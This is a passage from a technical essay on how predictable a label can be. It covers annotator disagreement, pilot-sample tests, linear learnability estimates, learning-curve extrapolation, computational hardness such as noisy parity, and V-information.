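The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The paper's own criterion for individual truths requires the labeller and pair variances to be much larger than the item variance. But the item variance was 0.94, about four times the pair variance of 0.23, and the labeller variance was 0.02. The large judge effect may only show that some of the four annotators were stricter than others.

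The odds ratios also follow partly from the definitions. An item counts as ambiguous if annotators accepted more than one label for it, so it almost has to have labels that differ from the consensus, and the annotators who gave its labels are less likely to have rejected them. The "trials" are two definitions of error applied to the same label, so the 0.22 does not measure fatigue or distraction. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one task, and that annotators may accept each other's labels because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

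### Language models and people disagree on the same texts

If a text is ambiguous, new readers should disagree about it too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this with yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. All three independently labelled 100 texts per study, and they gave 13 language models the same instructions. For each text, they set aside one person's label and called the text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they did not. They then measured how often the models matched the label set aside.

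In the seven studies where the researchers agreed more, the models' average agreement fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. In the other seven, it fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The models also disagreed more among themselves on texts that divided the researchers. The average of 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models answering "yes", rose from 0.075 to 0.250 in the first set of studies and from 0.085 to 0.239 in the second.

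Even a perfect predictor would show a similar fall in accuracy on texts where annotators disagree. In the four-group example, the best guess matches a third label 84% of the time when the first two labels agree and 68% of the time when they differ. If a model doesn't match one person's label on a disputed text, that is therefore poor evidence that the model is at fault.

The disputed texts may still have right answers. The same result would appear if the texts were difficult and people and models often missed the answer. Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer instructions and labelled the same texts again, and their agreement (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. They may have applied the new rules unusually consistently because they wrote them, but agreement between the researchers and most of the recent models also rose. At least part of the ambiguity was therefore in the instructions.

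A model can also be accurate on a task where experts disagree. Earlier studies had found that experts agreed 82–88% of the time on whether an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, was abnormal. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports that this range did not limit the accuracy of models on the TUAB dataset. One team had labelled the recordings, and the models could learn that team's judgement. Their accuracy shows that the recordings contained enough information to predict the team's labels, but not that the team was right about the patients. In some medical images, models have found information that experts could not see.

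### Why agreement does not prove a label right

Annotators who share a misconception will agree on the wrong label. James distinguishes reliability (annotators apply a scheme consistently) from validity (the scheme captures what it should). For example, annotators who mark a speech as "about security" whenever it contains the word "security" would agree almost perfectly but miss speeches about invasion that never use the word.

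A few labels can also match by chance, as three labels for a person in group C do a quarter of the time. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) used 12 inference items as quality checks because the original annotators had agreed on them unanimously, but new annotators disagreed even on these. People may also choose the same label for different reasons, as *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found in about 13% of its data.

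Mistakes that annotators share can distort a model's test score. Suppose the annotators' combined labels are wrong on 10% of items. A model that is always right would score 90% against them, while a model that had learned their mistakes would score 100%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that accuracy against combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on true accuracy, but this cannot hold for the second model, which scores 100% and is right on only 90% of items.

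### One correct label or a distribution of judgements

These difficulties lead to a dispute about what the target should be. The traditional view is that each item has one correct label and disagreement is noise, which better instructions, more annotators or expert review should remove. The opposing view is that some items have several valid labels, so the target is the distribution of judgements. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for differences between annotators, to avoid implying that someone must be wrong.

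Supporters of the second view often cite an experiment by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who collected 50 labels for each of nearly 500 inference items. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) summarises the experiment as showing that disagreement persisted as ratings accumulated and that noise alone could not explain it. Persistence by itself proves little, because if annotators made careless errors 10% of the time on every item, a minority of about 10% would remain however many people labelled it. A stable even split on some items and near unanimity on others is much harder to explain by careless errors, though a gap in the instructions could still cause it.

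An input can have several valid labels and still receive wrong ones. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) separates differences of perspective from errors caused by misread guidelines or lapses of attention. The subject of a task does not settle whether it has one valid label per input or several. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) notes that people disagree even about medical diagnoses and parts of speech, and describes the boundary between subjective and objective tasks as poorly defined.

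In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) use a threshold on alpha to decide whether to score models against the majority label or the distribution of annotators' answers. They used an existing dataset in which annotators had answered five questions about each of 300 TikTok posts. They chose the majority label for questions with an alpha of at least 0.667, such as whether a post was political (0.81), and the distribution for questions with a lower alpha, such as whether a post was intolerant (0.48). The rule is easy to apply, but a question about something rare can fall below the threshold even if annotators almost always agree, and a question above it can still include disputed posts.

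Röttger and colleagues argue that how to treat disagreement should depend on what the labels are for. A social media company that enforces a policy needs labels that follow it consistently, so it should treat disagreement as a fault in the guidelines or in how annotators applied them. A researcher studying what people find hateful should invite personal judgement and keep the differences between annotators. For the researcher, agreement coefficients at best measure how subjective the task is, and a low value does not make the dataset bad.

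The choice of target also changes the lowest achievable error. If the target in the four-group example is the label of a randomly chosen annotator, that error is 0.20. If the target is the majority label of a very large panel, the error is zero in every group except C, where the panel splits evenly and the label remains unpredictable.

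## What a small pilot sample can reveal

A pilot study may have only a few hundred examples with one label each, too few for most of the estimates described so far. It can still address easier questions, and the easiest is whether the target depends on the inputs at all.

### Testing for any dependence

A permutation test compares a model's score on the real data with its scores on data where only chance connects inputs and labels. According to Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, computational biologists use it extensively. It works as follows:

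1. Train a model on one part of the pilot data and score it on the rest.
2. Shuffle the labels among all the examples and leave the inputs in place. This breaks any link between the two but keeps the share of positives the same.
3. Train a new model on the shuffled data and score it in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Count the runs that scored at least as well as the original, including the original itself, and divide by the total, here 1,000. The result is the p-value.

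If the labels are independent of the inputs, the real data are equivalent to one more shuffle, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. Step 3 has to retrain the classifier after shuffling because the procedure tests whether a classifier can learn anything from the data, as *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains. Very small samples limit how low the p-value can go. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) notes that it cannot be lower than 1 divided by the number of possible relabellings. Three positives and three negatives allow only 20 relabellings, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.05.

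In the four-group example, ten people from each group are almost always enough to give a p-value below 0.05, if the score measures how much the groups' shares of positives differ. Weaker dependence is much harder to detect. Suppose the only input is the answer to a yes-or-no question that divides the population in half, with 60% positives among those who answer "yes" and 55% among the rest. In a pilot with 200 people, a test that compares the two shares has only about an 11% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05.

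A high p-value is therefore evidence of independence only if the test had a good chance of detecting dependence, which is called its power. To estimate power, the researcher chooses the weakest dependence that would matter, simulates many datasets of the pilot's size with that dependence, and counts how often the test detects it. For the yes-or-no question, 80% power requires about 3,060 people.

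Power also depends on the model and the score. "Positive" is the best guess whichever way a person answers the question, so a test based on accuracy would hardly detect the difference between the two answers, however many people took part. A linear model would miss a label that depends on the last digit of a person's height. A power calculation applies only to the kind of dependence the researcher simulated.

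A low p-value does not show that the dependence is useful. With 100,000 people, the yes-or-no question would produce a tiny p-value, but the Bayes error would still be 0.425, the same as without the question.

### Estimating what a linear model could explain

A pilot sample can sometimes show how predictable a target is even when the sample is too small to train a useful predictor. Kong and Valiant (2019) prove this in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* for linear prediction, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs.

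The simplest result assumes that the researcher knows the covariance of the inputs, which is how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. The researcher can then transform the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The label also has mean 0 and variance 1. Then the best weight for input k is β_k = E[y x_k], and the best linear predictor explains a share of the label's variance equal to the sum of the squared weights, ‖β‖².

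Estimating this sum does not require estimating the weights. Take two independent examples, (x, y) and (x′, y′), and multiply their labels by the inner product of their inputs, x·x′ = Σ x_k x′_k. The expected value is

E[y y′ (x·x′)] = Σ E[y x_k] E[y′ x′_k] = Σ β_k² = ‖β‖².

The product is large and positive when two people with similar inputs have similar labels. Its average over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs estimates the explainable share.

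In the four-group example, the transformed group indicators of two people have an inner product of 3 if they belong to the same group and −1 if they do not. The product of their standardised labels averages 0.483 within a group and −0.161 between groups. A quarter of all pairs come from the same group, so the inner product times the label product averages ¼ × 3 × 0.483 + ¾ × (−1) × (−0.161) = 0.483 over all pairs. This is the highest possible R-squared from the opening section.

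The method needs few examples because n examples form about n²/2 pairs. If the labels are pure noise, the product for one pair has a variance of d, since the inner product adds up d terms. Averaging over all the pairs, which are uncorrelated, reduces the standard deviation to about √(2d)/n, which is small once n is well above √d. Learning the predictor requires n well above d, because it means estimating d separate weights whose squared errors add up to about d/n.

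One of Kong and Valiant's simulations had 10,000 inputs, and noise made up a third of the label's variance, so the inputs could explain the other 67%. The table gives values calculated for this setting, assuming Gaussian inputs and weights in a random direction.

| Labelled examples | Standard deviation of the estimated share | Share explained by the best predictor trained on them |
|---|---|---|
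| 100 | 1.4 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 33% |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 63% |

With 1,000 examples, a trained predictor would look almost worthless, but the estimate from pairs of examples would show that a linear model could explain roughly two thirds of the variance given enough training data. With 100 examples, which is exactly √d, the estimate is useless, so "on the order of √d" means several times √d in practice. Below some constant multiple of √d, no algorithm can reliably distinguish pure noise from a label that is 99% signal.

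The estimate measures only the share of the label's variation that a linear function of the inputs can explain, though it does not require the true relationship to be linear. If the label is the product of two independent inputs, this share is zero even though the inputs determine the label. A high estimate therefore shows that the target is predictable, but a low one rules out only linear predictors.

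### When the covariance is unknown

Estimating the covariance takes on the order of d examples, but they do not need labels. A hospital with 100,000 unlabelled records and 1,000 diagnosed ones could use all the records to standardise the inputs, then apply the pair method to the diagnosed ones.

Without such data, the pair products give too much weight to directions in which the inputs vary widely. If Σ is the covariance matrix, the products estimate βᵀΣ²β instead of the explained variance, βᵀΣβ. Kong and Valiant correct this with longer chains of examples. The inner product of examples 1 and 2, times the inner product of examples 2 and 3, times the labels of examples 1 and 3, estimates βᵀΣ³β. Chains of four examples estimate βᵀΣ⁴β, and so on. A weighted sum of these quantities approximates βᵀΣβ, just as a polynomial made of x², x³ and higher powers can approximate x.

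This requires a larger sample. If the weights and the variances of the inputs have fixed upper limits, an error of about ε takes on the order of d^(1−√ε) examples, where d is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and ε = 0.04, that is about 1,600 before constant factors, which can be large. If no direction varies much less than the others, the requirement falls to d^(1−1/log(1/ε)). Kong and Valiant prove that neither rate can be improved. Earlier researchers had conjectured that every method would need at least on the order of d examples.

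For two-class targets, the theory assumes Gaussian inputs, equally common classes and a label probability that is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the inputs. MNIST breaks these assumptions, but the method still gave a reasonable estimate of the best linear classifier's error at separating the digits 0–4 from 5–9 using 784 pixels, with fewer than 400 labelled images. Even with 1,500 training images, ordinary logistic regression fitted the training set perfectly and failed to generalise.

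Kong and Valiant suggest using such estimates to decide what to measure next, for example whether to collect more genetic or more epigenetic data on patients. The comparison should include combinations of inputs. *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* (Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues, 2003) gives an example with three correlated inputs that explain 8%, 21% and 75% of the variance on their own. The two weakest together explain 95%, more than either pair that includes the strongest, so a pilot that tested each input separately would have discarded the best pair.

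### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Kong and Valiant also prove that their limits on the weights and variances are necessary. Without them, for some constant c, no algorithm can distinguish a perfectly linear label from pure noise with probability greater than 2/3 using c·d examples, where d is the number of inputs. This is because a combination of inputs that barely varies could have an enormous weight and determine the label.

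The problem is even harder if the relationship can take any form. Suppose the inputs place each person in one of N equally likely cells, and consider two worlds. In one, each person's label is a separate fair coin flip, so the Bayes error is 0.5. In the other, a single fair coin flip per cell sets the label for everyone in that cell, so the Bayes error is 0. If every person in the sample comes from a different cell, the labels are independent coin flips in both worlds, and no analysis of the sample can tell the two apart.

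A pilot sample starts to provide useful evidence when two people share a cell. The chance that n people all come from different cells is about exp(−n²/2N), as in the birthday problem. With a million cells, a sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of containing no repeat, while a sample of 4,500 would contain about ten matching pairs. The labels within every pair would agree in the world with fixed labels, but at least one pair would almost certainly disagree in the coin-flip world. Distinguishing the worlds therefore takes on the order of √N examples, but predicting the fixed labels takes on the order of N. Those 4,500 people would cover fewer than one cell in 200, so a model trained on them would predict the fixed labels with 50.2% accuracy.

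Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996), use these two worlds to prove that every estimator, at every sample size, has an expected error of at least 0.25, or arbitrarily close to it, on some population. An estimate that is the same in both worlds must be wrong by at least 0.25 on average, because the true values are 0 and 0.5. The result holds at every sample size because N can be arbitrarily large. No estimator therefore has a better worst case than always answering "0.25" without collecting any data, which is never off by more than 0.25.

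That worst case changes with the sample size, but holding the population fixed does not guarantee a rate at which the error shrinks either. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) prove this in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*. For any estimation method and any sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly (1/log n, for example), there is a single population on which the method's expected error is at least as large as the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes. Some methods approach the right answer on every population, but nobody can say in advance how large a sample they will need.

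Assuming smoothness makes a guarantee possible again. Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues extend the impossibility result to squared error, then assume that the average outcome changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs. They match each example with a near neighbour and take half the average squared difference between the two labels. If the neighbours had identical inputs, this would equal the irreducible error on average. In the four-group example, two people from the same group have different labels 25.25% of the time, and half of that, about 0.126, is the irreducible variance.

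With bounded outcomes and d inputs, the error of this estimate shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2) when d is three or four, and n^(−2/d) when d is five or more. Training a predictor and measuring its error on held-out data has a weaker guarantee, n^(−2/(d+2)). A single neighbour's label is a poor prediction, but the averaging removes most of its noise, so it gives a better estimate of the limit. The estimate's guarantee depends on the smoothness assumption, which a pilot sample cannot confirm.

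### Extrapolating a learning curve

A more common approach is to train a model on increasing amounts of data and project where its error will level off. The usual formula is

error(n) = E + A·n^(−α),

where n is the number of training examples, E is the floor, and A and α describe how far above it the curve starts and how fast it falls.

Suppose a model's error in the four-group population is 32.0% after 1,000 examples, 28.0% after 2,000 and 25.3% after 4,000. The first doubling reduces the error by 4.0 points and the second by 2.7, about a third less. If the improvement keeps shrinking by a third with each doubling, the remaining improvements add up to 5.3 points and the error levels off at 20%, the true Bayes error.

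Small measurement errors change this answer a lot. If the last measurement had been one percentage point higher, the fitted floor would be 25%, and if it had been one point lower, the floor would be −16%, which is impossible. At this error rate, the measurement has a standard error of one point even with 1,900 test cases. More measurements along the curve would help, but a high floor with a fast decline and a low floor with a slow decline look alike over a short range. In the FeeBee experiments, extrapolated nearest-neighbour errors were also among the less reliable estimates.

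The same term appears in the scaling laws of language models, which add a separate declining term for model size:

loss = E + A / (parameters)^α + B / (training tokens)^β.

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and researchers often interpret it as the entropy of the text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated it at 1.69 nats per token in their 2022 "Chinchilla" study. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data they had reconstructed from one of the study's charts and obtained 1.82. For a model with a loss of 1.9, the higher estimate cuts the possible improvement by more than half, from 0.21 nats to 0.08.

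Even a precisely fitted floor applies only to the kind of model that produced the curve. In the four-group example, a model that cannot distinguish group A from group D would level off at 42.5%, however much data it received. The estimated floor also assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the measured range.

### Limits to learning in economic prediction

Economists cannot extend a learning curve by collecting more data, because the stock market has only one history. Models that predict monthly market returns typically have an R-squared of 1–2% on new data, and many do worse than a constant forecast, which makes their R-squared negative. In *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025) argue that the target can be much more predictable than such results suggest. In a May 2026 presentation, they describe the practical question as whether to license a $2 million dataset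 or have a team spend a year searching it.

Their method corrects a model's score for the noise it must have absorbed in training. It applies to models whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, is one example. Each training label contains noise with variance σ², so the noise in a prediction has a variance of σ² times the sum of the squared weights. Let L be the average of this sum over the test cases. Chen and colleagues call it the limits-to-learning gap. The noise in the test labels adds another σ², and any systematic error only makes things worse, so in large samples

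test error ≥ σ²(1 + L).

The test error and L are both measurable, which gives an upper limit on σ² and therefore a lower limit on the highest achievable R-squared:

highest R² ≥ (R² on test data + L) / (1 + L).

The nearest-neighbour rule shows how much this correction can matter. It copies one training label, so its single weight is 1 and L is 1. In the four-group example, its squared error is 0.2525 and the variance of the target is 0.244, so its R-squared is −0.03. The formula converts this into (−0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.48, which is the true maximum. Nearly half the variance is therefore predictable, even though the rule does worse than a constant forecast. If the labels had been pure noise, the R-squared would have been −1 and the lower limit zero.

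Chen and colleagues applied the method to monthly American financial data, with 1933–1989 for training and 1990–2024 for testing. They tried to predict the part of each series that its own previous value did not explain. The inputs were the market's excess return and other financial indicators, which they converted into up to 20,000 random nonlinear features of two types, tanh and ReLU. The table compares the resulting 95% lower limits with the best R-squared any of their models achieved.

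| Target | Lower limit, tanh features | Lower limit, ReLU features | Best R² achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market returns | 9% | 19% | 2% |
| Dividend-price ratio | 24% | 33% | 2% |
| Earnings-price ratio | 26% | 38% | 15% |
| Dividend payout ratio | 67% | 41% | 42% |
| Treasury bill rate | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Term spread | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Inflation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all 14 targets, the tanh limits had a correlation of 0.80 with the best results of the more flexible models, so they seem to help identify which targets are worth pursuing. The term spread had a lower limit of zero, but one model still reached 8% on it, so a lower limit of zero is not evidence that a target is unpredictable.

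The result for market returns is the most surprising and the least secure. No model came close to the limit, so the formula is the only evidence of hidden predictability. Each limit in the table is also the highest of several 95% limits, calculated for different feature counts, so it has more than a 5% chance of being too high.

A poor score can also come from a badly chosen setting. Laguerre (2026) proves in *Is sophistication a panacea?* that ridge regression on random features cannot beat a forecast of zero if the penalty is below a certain level, however strong the signal. If the relationship between the inputs and returns changes after training, the model needs a stronger signal to beat that forecast. These results support the view that a model's failure is weak evidence about the target, but they also mean that an investor who has only past data may be unable to exploit returns that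 are predictable in principle.

The formula depends most on the assumption that the noise has constant variance. Suppose returns are pure noise, but their variance is 20% lower in the training period than in the test period. A model with L = 1 would then have an R-squared of −0.8 instead of −1, and the formula would wrongly imply that at least 10% of the variance is predictable. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by dividing each series by its recent volatility. When they simulated unpredictable returns with changing volatility, the 95% limits correctly stayed below the true value of zero.

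## When the information is present but cannot be extracted

The Bayes error does not account for computation, so a target can have a Bayes error of zero and still be unpredictable in practice. The label that depends on the last digit of a person's height is a mild case. In harder cases, people know exactly what kind of pattern to look for and still cannot find it.

### Parity

Suppose each input is a string of 100 independent fair bits. The label is the parity of some hidden subset of those bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who knows the subset can predict every label, so the Bayes error is zero and the inputs carry one full bit of information about the label.

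Yet no smaller part of the subset carries any of that information. If the subset has ten members, someone who knows nine of them can predict the label no better than chance, because the tenth bit decides whether the total is odd. Any set of inputs that leaves out at least one of the ten is independent of the label, even if it contains the other 99 inputs.

Most of the methods described so far would therefore make the label look random. Testing the inputs one at a time would find no relationship with the label, and the best linear predictor would explain none of its variance. The nearest of 10,000 examples typically differs from a new case in about 30 of the 100 bits, and its label matches only half the time.

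Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the subset easily. Let s_j be 1 if bit j belongs to the hidden subset and 0 if it does not. Each example then gives one equation,

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀₀x₁₀₀ = y (mod 2),

where "mod 2" means that only the oddness of the sum matters. With 110 examples, the equations have a single solution more than 99.9% of the time, and a computer finds it almost instantly. The calculation also tests whether there is a pattern at all. If the labels were coin flips, the chance that any subset would fit all 110 of them is about one in 1,000.

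Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, does badly on the same problem once the subset is large. It adjusts the network's weights using averages over many examples, and the hidden subset affects those averages only through correlations between the label and functions of the inputs. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and no single function can correlate strongly with many of them. If the labels are written as +1 and −1, and a function's values lie between −1 and +1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten bits out of 100, so a typical correlation is no larger than about one in four million, and detecting it above the sampling noise would take trillions of examples.

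*Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Lange and Qiao, 2025) cites a general version of this result. For methods that use only such averages, the work needed to learn a label that depends on k of n bits grows as n raised to a power proportional to k. Practical training uses finite batches of examples, so the bound describes an idealised version of it.

Gaussian elimination is not subject to the bound because it uses each equation exactly, but it has to store about n² bits. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) cite a 2018 theorem by Raz showing that any learner whose memory grows more slowly than n² needs exponentially many examples.

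### Noisy labels and encrypted text

Now suppose that each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, which raises the Bayes error to 0.10. In principle, 500 examples still identify the subset, because the right one predicts about 90% of the labels and almost certainly no wrong one predicts more than 80%. But finding it this way requires comparing about 10³⁰ subsets.

Gaussian elimination now fails, because a single wrong equation usually leads to a wrong solution. Someone could repeatedly draw 100 examples at random, solve the equations and check the solution on other examples. All 100 labels would be right about once in 38,000 attempts, which is manageable. With 500 bits, all 500 labels would be right about once in 10²³ attempts.

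Cryptographers conjecture that no efficient method exists for large instances. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, describe this conjecture as a foundational assumption in cryptography, on which researchers have built several kinds of encryption. It is still unknown whether the conjecture follows from more basic assumptions about the hardest instances of a problem. Small instances are solvable, even by neural networks. Jiang, Wen and Chen (2023) designed two-layer networks for problems with few bits and a lot of noise. On a problem with 26 bits, which have only 67 million subsets, and 49.8% of the labels flipped, their networks were faster than a standard algorithm that had taken 3.12 days on 64 processor cores.

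Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a more familiar example, messages encrypted with RSA, a public-key encryption scheme. Someone with the public key and unlimited computation could recover every message, so the encrypted and plain text have the same mutual information with any label, such as whether the message is a complaint. But a text classifier given the encrypted messages would do no better than guessing from the base rate.

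The classifier would do equally badly if the sender had used a one-time pad, which combines each message with a fresh random key of the same length. The encrypted text would then be independent of the message, so no amount of computation would help. The Bayes error is very different in the two cases, but a data scientist who looked only at the classifier's results could not tell them apart.

Claims that a pattern is infeasible to find depend on unproved conjectures, and some of these have recently failed. In October 2026, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how hard a basic logic problem is. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected schemes, but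 said the newer "post-quantum" standards were not among them.

### Detecting a pattern is about as hard as learning it

Kothari and Livni (2017) prove in *Agnostic Learning by Refuting* that a feasibility check, which only has to establish whether a pattern exists, saves only a limited amount of computation compared with finding the pattern.

In a task called refutation, the tester chooses a class of rules, such as all parities, and receives m labelled examples. With probability at least 2/3, the test must return "structure" if some rule in the class correlates with the labels, and "noise" if the labels are fair coin flips. In all other cases it may return either. With labels of +1 and −1, a rule correlates with the labels if the average product of its predictions and the labels is at least δ, which means that its error is at most (1 − δ)/2.

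Edmonds, Nikolov and Pitassi (2022), in *Learning versus Refutation in Noninteractive Local Differential Privacy*, describe refutation as a more basic version of estimating the lowest error that any rule in the class can achieve. An accurate estimate of that error would also distinguish structure from noise, so if refutation is infeasible, the estimation is too.

A learner can easily be turned into a test by training it on half the data and checking whether its predictions beat chance on the other half. Kothari and Livni show how to do the reverse and turn any efficient test into an efficient learner.

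1. Take m real examples and replace their labels with coin flips, one at a time. The probability that the test answers "structure" starts at 2/3 or more and ends at 1/3 or less, so at some step it must fall by at least 1/(3m).
2. The datasets before and after that step differ only in whether one example has its real label or a coin flip. The real label therefore makes the answer "structure" slightly more likely.
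3. To predict the label of a new input, put the input in that example's place and run the test once with each possible label. Choose the label for which the test answers "structure", and guess if both runs give the same answer.
4. Since the right position is unknown, build a predictor for every position and keep the one that does best on fresh examples.

This predictor is right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(3m), which is 50.03% for m = 1,000. A standard technique called boosting then combines many such weak predictors into a strong one. The final error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most δ + ε, where ε is any margin the user chooses. The strong predictor does not have to belong to the class.

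The whole procedure uses on the order of m³/ε² examples and runs the test about m²/ε² times. (Kothari and Livni's informal summary gives O(m) examples, but their proof gives the larger figure.) If a test needs 1,000 examples and ε is 0.1, the learner needs about 100 billion, ignoring constant factors. The theorem is therefore of little use for building learners, but it shows that a problem with no efficient learner has no efficient test either.

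In *On Learning vs. Refutation*, Vadhan (2017) independently proved a similar equivalence for labels that follow a rule in the class without noise. For parity, the test has to detect that a system of equations with random right-hand sides has no solution, which Gaussian elimination does. Vadhan's result covers learners that work for every input distribution, while Kothari and Livni's also covers learners for one particular distribution, because their boosting method changes only the labels.

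These theorems are consistent with the test for linear prediction, which needs on the order of √d examples for d inputs, while learning the predictor takes on the order of d. Converting that test into a learner would take about d^1.5 examples, which is more than ordinary regression needs. With 10,000 inputs, the converted learner would need about a million examples instead of 10,000. A test can therefore save a lot of data when learning is feasible. But when learning is infeasible, testing is too, because converting a test into a learner multiplies the data and running time by at most a polynomial factor.

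So if the cryptographers' conjecture is right, no efficient analysis of a sample can distinguish noisy-parity labels from coin flips. A minimum-error estimate near 50% may be off by 40 points, and no other efficient estimator would do reliably better.

Someone who could set the 100 bits and observe the label could flip one bit at a time to see which flips change the label, repeating each comparison on different strings to average out the noise. For labels that depend on k of n bits, Lange and Qiao cite methods of this kind whose running time is a polynomial in n multiplied by 2 to a power proportional to k. They also prove a limit on this advantage for learners that must either return a nearly optimal predictor or report that the inputs are not distributed as assumed. Choosing inputs cannot make such a learner much faster than the best ordinary learner, which only receives random examples.

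### Information that a given family of predictors can use

Xu and colleagues replace mutual information with a quantity that depends on who is predicting. It starts with a predictive family V, the set of predictors that someone is able or willing to use. Each predictor f returns a probability forecast, either from an input x or from no input at all. The V-entropy is the lowest expected log loss that the family can achieve:

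H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[x](y) ].

H_V(Y) is the corresponding minimum without any input, and V-information is the difference between the two:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, V-information is proportional to the R-squared of linear regression. Xu and colleagues require V to include the option of ignoring the input, which ensures that V-information is never negative. Unlike mutual information, V-information from X to Y can differ from V-information from Y to X. For example, computing the product of two large primes is much easier than recovering the primes from their product.

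In the four-group example, the V-information for a family that can use the group freely is 0.410 bits, which equals the full mutual information. It falls to 0.053 bits for a family that cannot distinguish A from D.

Processing the inputs can raise V-information, but it can never raise mutual information. Suppose two yes-or-no answers together identify a person's group, and each predictor in the family may read only one of them.

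| Group | η | First answer | Second answer | Do the answers differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | no | no | no |
| B | 0.80 | yes | yes | no |
| C | 0.50 | yes | no | yes |
| D | 0.05 | no | yes | yes |

The second answer is the more useful of the two, providing 0.068 bits about the label and allowing an error of 0.35. Suppose the first answer is replaced with the parity of the two, which records whether they differ. This new column separates A and B from C and D, so it alone provides 0.288 bits and allows an error of 0.20, the Bayes error. The mutual information between the two columns together and the label is 0.410 bits both before and after the replacement. Decrypting a message has the same effect on a much larger scale.

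In the case Turgeman and Tirer studied, processing helped because training data were scarce. Here it helped because the family could not have used both answers, however many examples it had.

### V-information for single examples

The pointwise version compares two forecasts for one example. If f is the family's best predictor with the input and g its best predictor without it, the pointwise V-information of the pair (x, y) is

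log₂ f[x](y) − log₂ g(y).

Its average over all examples is the V-information. The table gives the values in bits for the four-group example, with a model family that can use the group freely.

| Group | Label positive | Label negative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | −3.09 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.48 | −1.09 | 0.16 |
| C | −0.20 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| D | −3.52 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, a negative value means that the predictor would have done better on that example without the input. The label may still be correct. One person in five in group B has a value of −1.09, but an annotation error in that group would produce the same number, so the value alone is not enough to tell an unlikely outcome from a mistake. Values near zero for both labels, as in group C, are more informative about the input because they show that it barely changes the forecast from the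 base rate.

### Estimating V-information means fitting models

Xu and colleagues estimate V-information by subtracting the log losses of two fitted models, as McAllester and Stratos did for mutual information, but both models must come from the family V. Because the family is fixed in advance, they can guarantee the accuracy of the result in both directions, which nobody can do for mutual information without further assumptions. If all log-probabilities lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the error is at most

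4R + 2B √( 2 ln(1/δ) / N ).

N is the number of examples, δ is now the permitted chance of failure, and R measures how well a family of this size can fit random labels. Both terms typically shrink like 1/√N.

The guarantee is loose in practice. Suppose every predictor gives each label at least a 1% chance. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.25 nats, while the entropy of a two-class label is at most 0.69 nats. Reducing the term to 0.025 nats takes a million examples.

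The guarantee also assumes that the fitting procedure finds the best predictor in the family. A small neural network with the right weights can compute the parity of ten bits, so the V-information for a family of such networks is one bit. If training never finds those weights, the estimate is zero. An estimate of V-information therefore depends on whether training succeeds, as any trained model's score does, and estimating it for a large network requires the full training run that a feasibility study is meant to avoid. A small family, such as linear models on existing embeddings, takes little compute to fit but gives only a lower bound on the information that a larger family containing it could use.

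### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues object that V-entropy limits the computation needed to make a prediction but ignores the computation needed to find the predictor. Their alternative splits the information in a dataset into two parts. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, take the one that minimises

length of the program in bits + expected log loss on the data in bits.

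The log loss of that program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how random the data look to an observer with limited time. Its length is the epiplexity, which measures how much structure the observer can extract.

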